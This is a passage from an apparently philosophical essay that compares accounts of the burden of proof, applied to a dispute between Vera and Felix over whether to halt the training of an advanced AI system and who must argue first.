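Omar doesn't have to argue first on any of the accounts unless Vera's view is already established. But Vera doesn't have to argue first either on Ullmann-Margalit's account or on Hahn and Oaksford's, and on Kauffeld's she does only if she asked for a hearing.

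The accounts differ on whether Vera and Felix both owe a defence when he denies her claim. In pragma-dialectics both do, and the only open question is who goes first. The same is true in Walton's theory if they are trying to persuade each other. Dare and Kingsbury would also have both of them give reasons. A debate judge would let Felix win a draw, and Ullmann-Margalit's account doesn't address the question. Vera and Felix may also disagree about how strong a case each of them needs, especially since his claim is stronger than hers.

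In the call for a halt, Kauffeld and the debate coaches assign the burden of proof according to who is proposing something, so it can move when Felix speaks first. Ullmann-Margalit assigns it according to which mistake is worse, so for her it stays where it was. Whately and the pragma-dialecticians go by what is already in place in the world or between the parties.

### What a defender of each account can say

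Whately's defenders can say that he was advising speakers, who can usually find out what their audience regards as established. Felix would know this about his shareholders, and Vera about her campaign group. That knowledge helps each of them prepare a speech, but a government has to adopt a single policy for both audiences.

A debate coach can reply that legislatures settle the wording too. Once a senator has introduced a bill to halt training, everyone knows what the resolution is and who has to defend it. This is true of legislatures, but it means the companies gain from any delay in introducing a bill.

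Rescher's best reply is that people can compare sources by their track records. Vera and Felix could check who had predicted the behaviour of recent models more accurately. That would be worth doing, although nobody has a track record of predicting systems more capable than people.

On the halt, a defender of Ullmann-Margalit can reply that Vera and Felix now know they disagree about how bad each mistake would be, and can argue about that instead of repeating "prove it". This is the strongest of the replies because it gives them something useful to do next.

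Kauffeld's defender can point out that Felix can hardly train a large system without asking other people for something, since he needs money, electricity and customers, and he owes reasons to each person he asks. But he owes reasons only to those people, and an investor may ask about profits without ever asking whether the system could escape.

A pragma-dialectician can say that disputing who goes first doesn't release anyone from the duty to defend a standpoint, and that a committee chair can call one witness before the other. Walton's defender can reply similarly about purpose, since a hearing normally has a purpose before anybody speaks. Both replies work where there is a chair or a hearing.

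People who build formal models can say that they never claimed to allocate burdens, and that their models let legislators see what a rule would do before adopting it. Vera could show a committee which systems her rule would stop, and Felix could do the same for his.

Hahn and Oaksford can reply that Vera and Felix should be discussing how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, and that arguing about who must go first only delays this. But if they still disagree after comparing their estimates, someone has to decide whether the training goes ahead. Dare and Kingsbury would have Felix show that the training is safe, but he can object that a halt could also do serious harm. Their best answer is that he chose to build the system and the people it might harm had no say.
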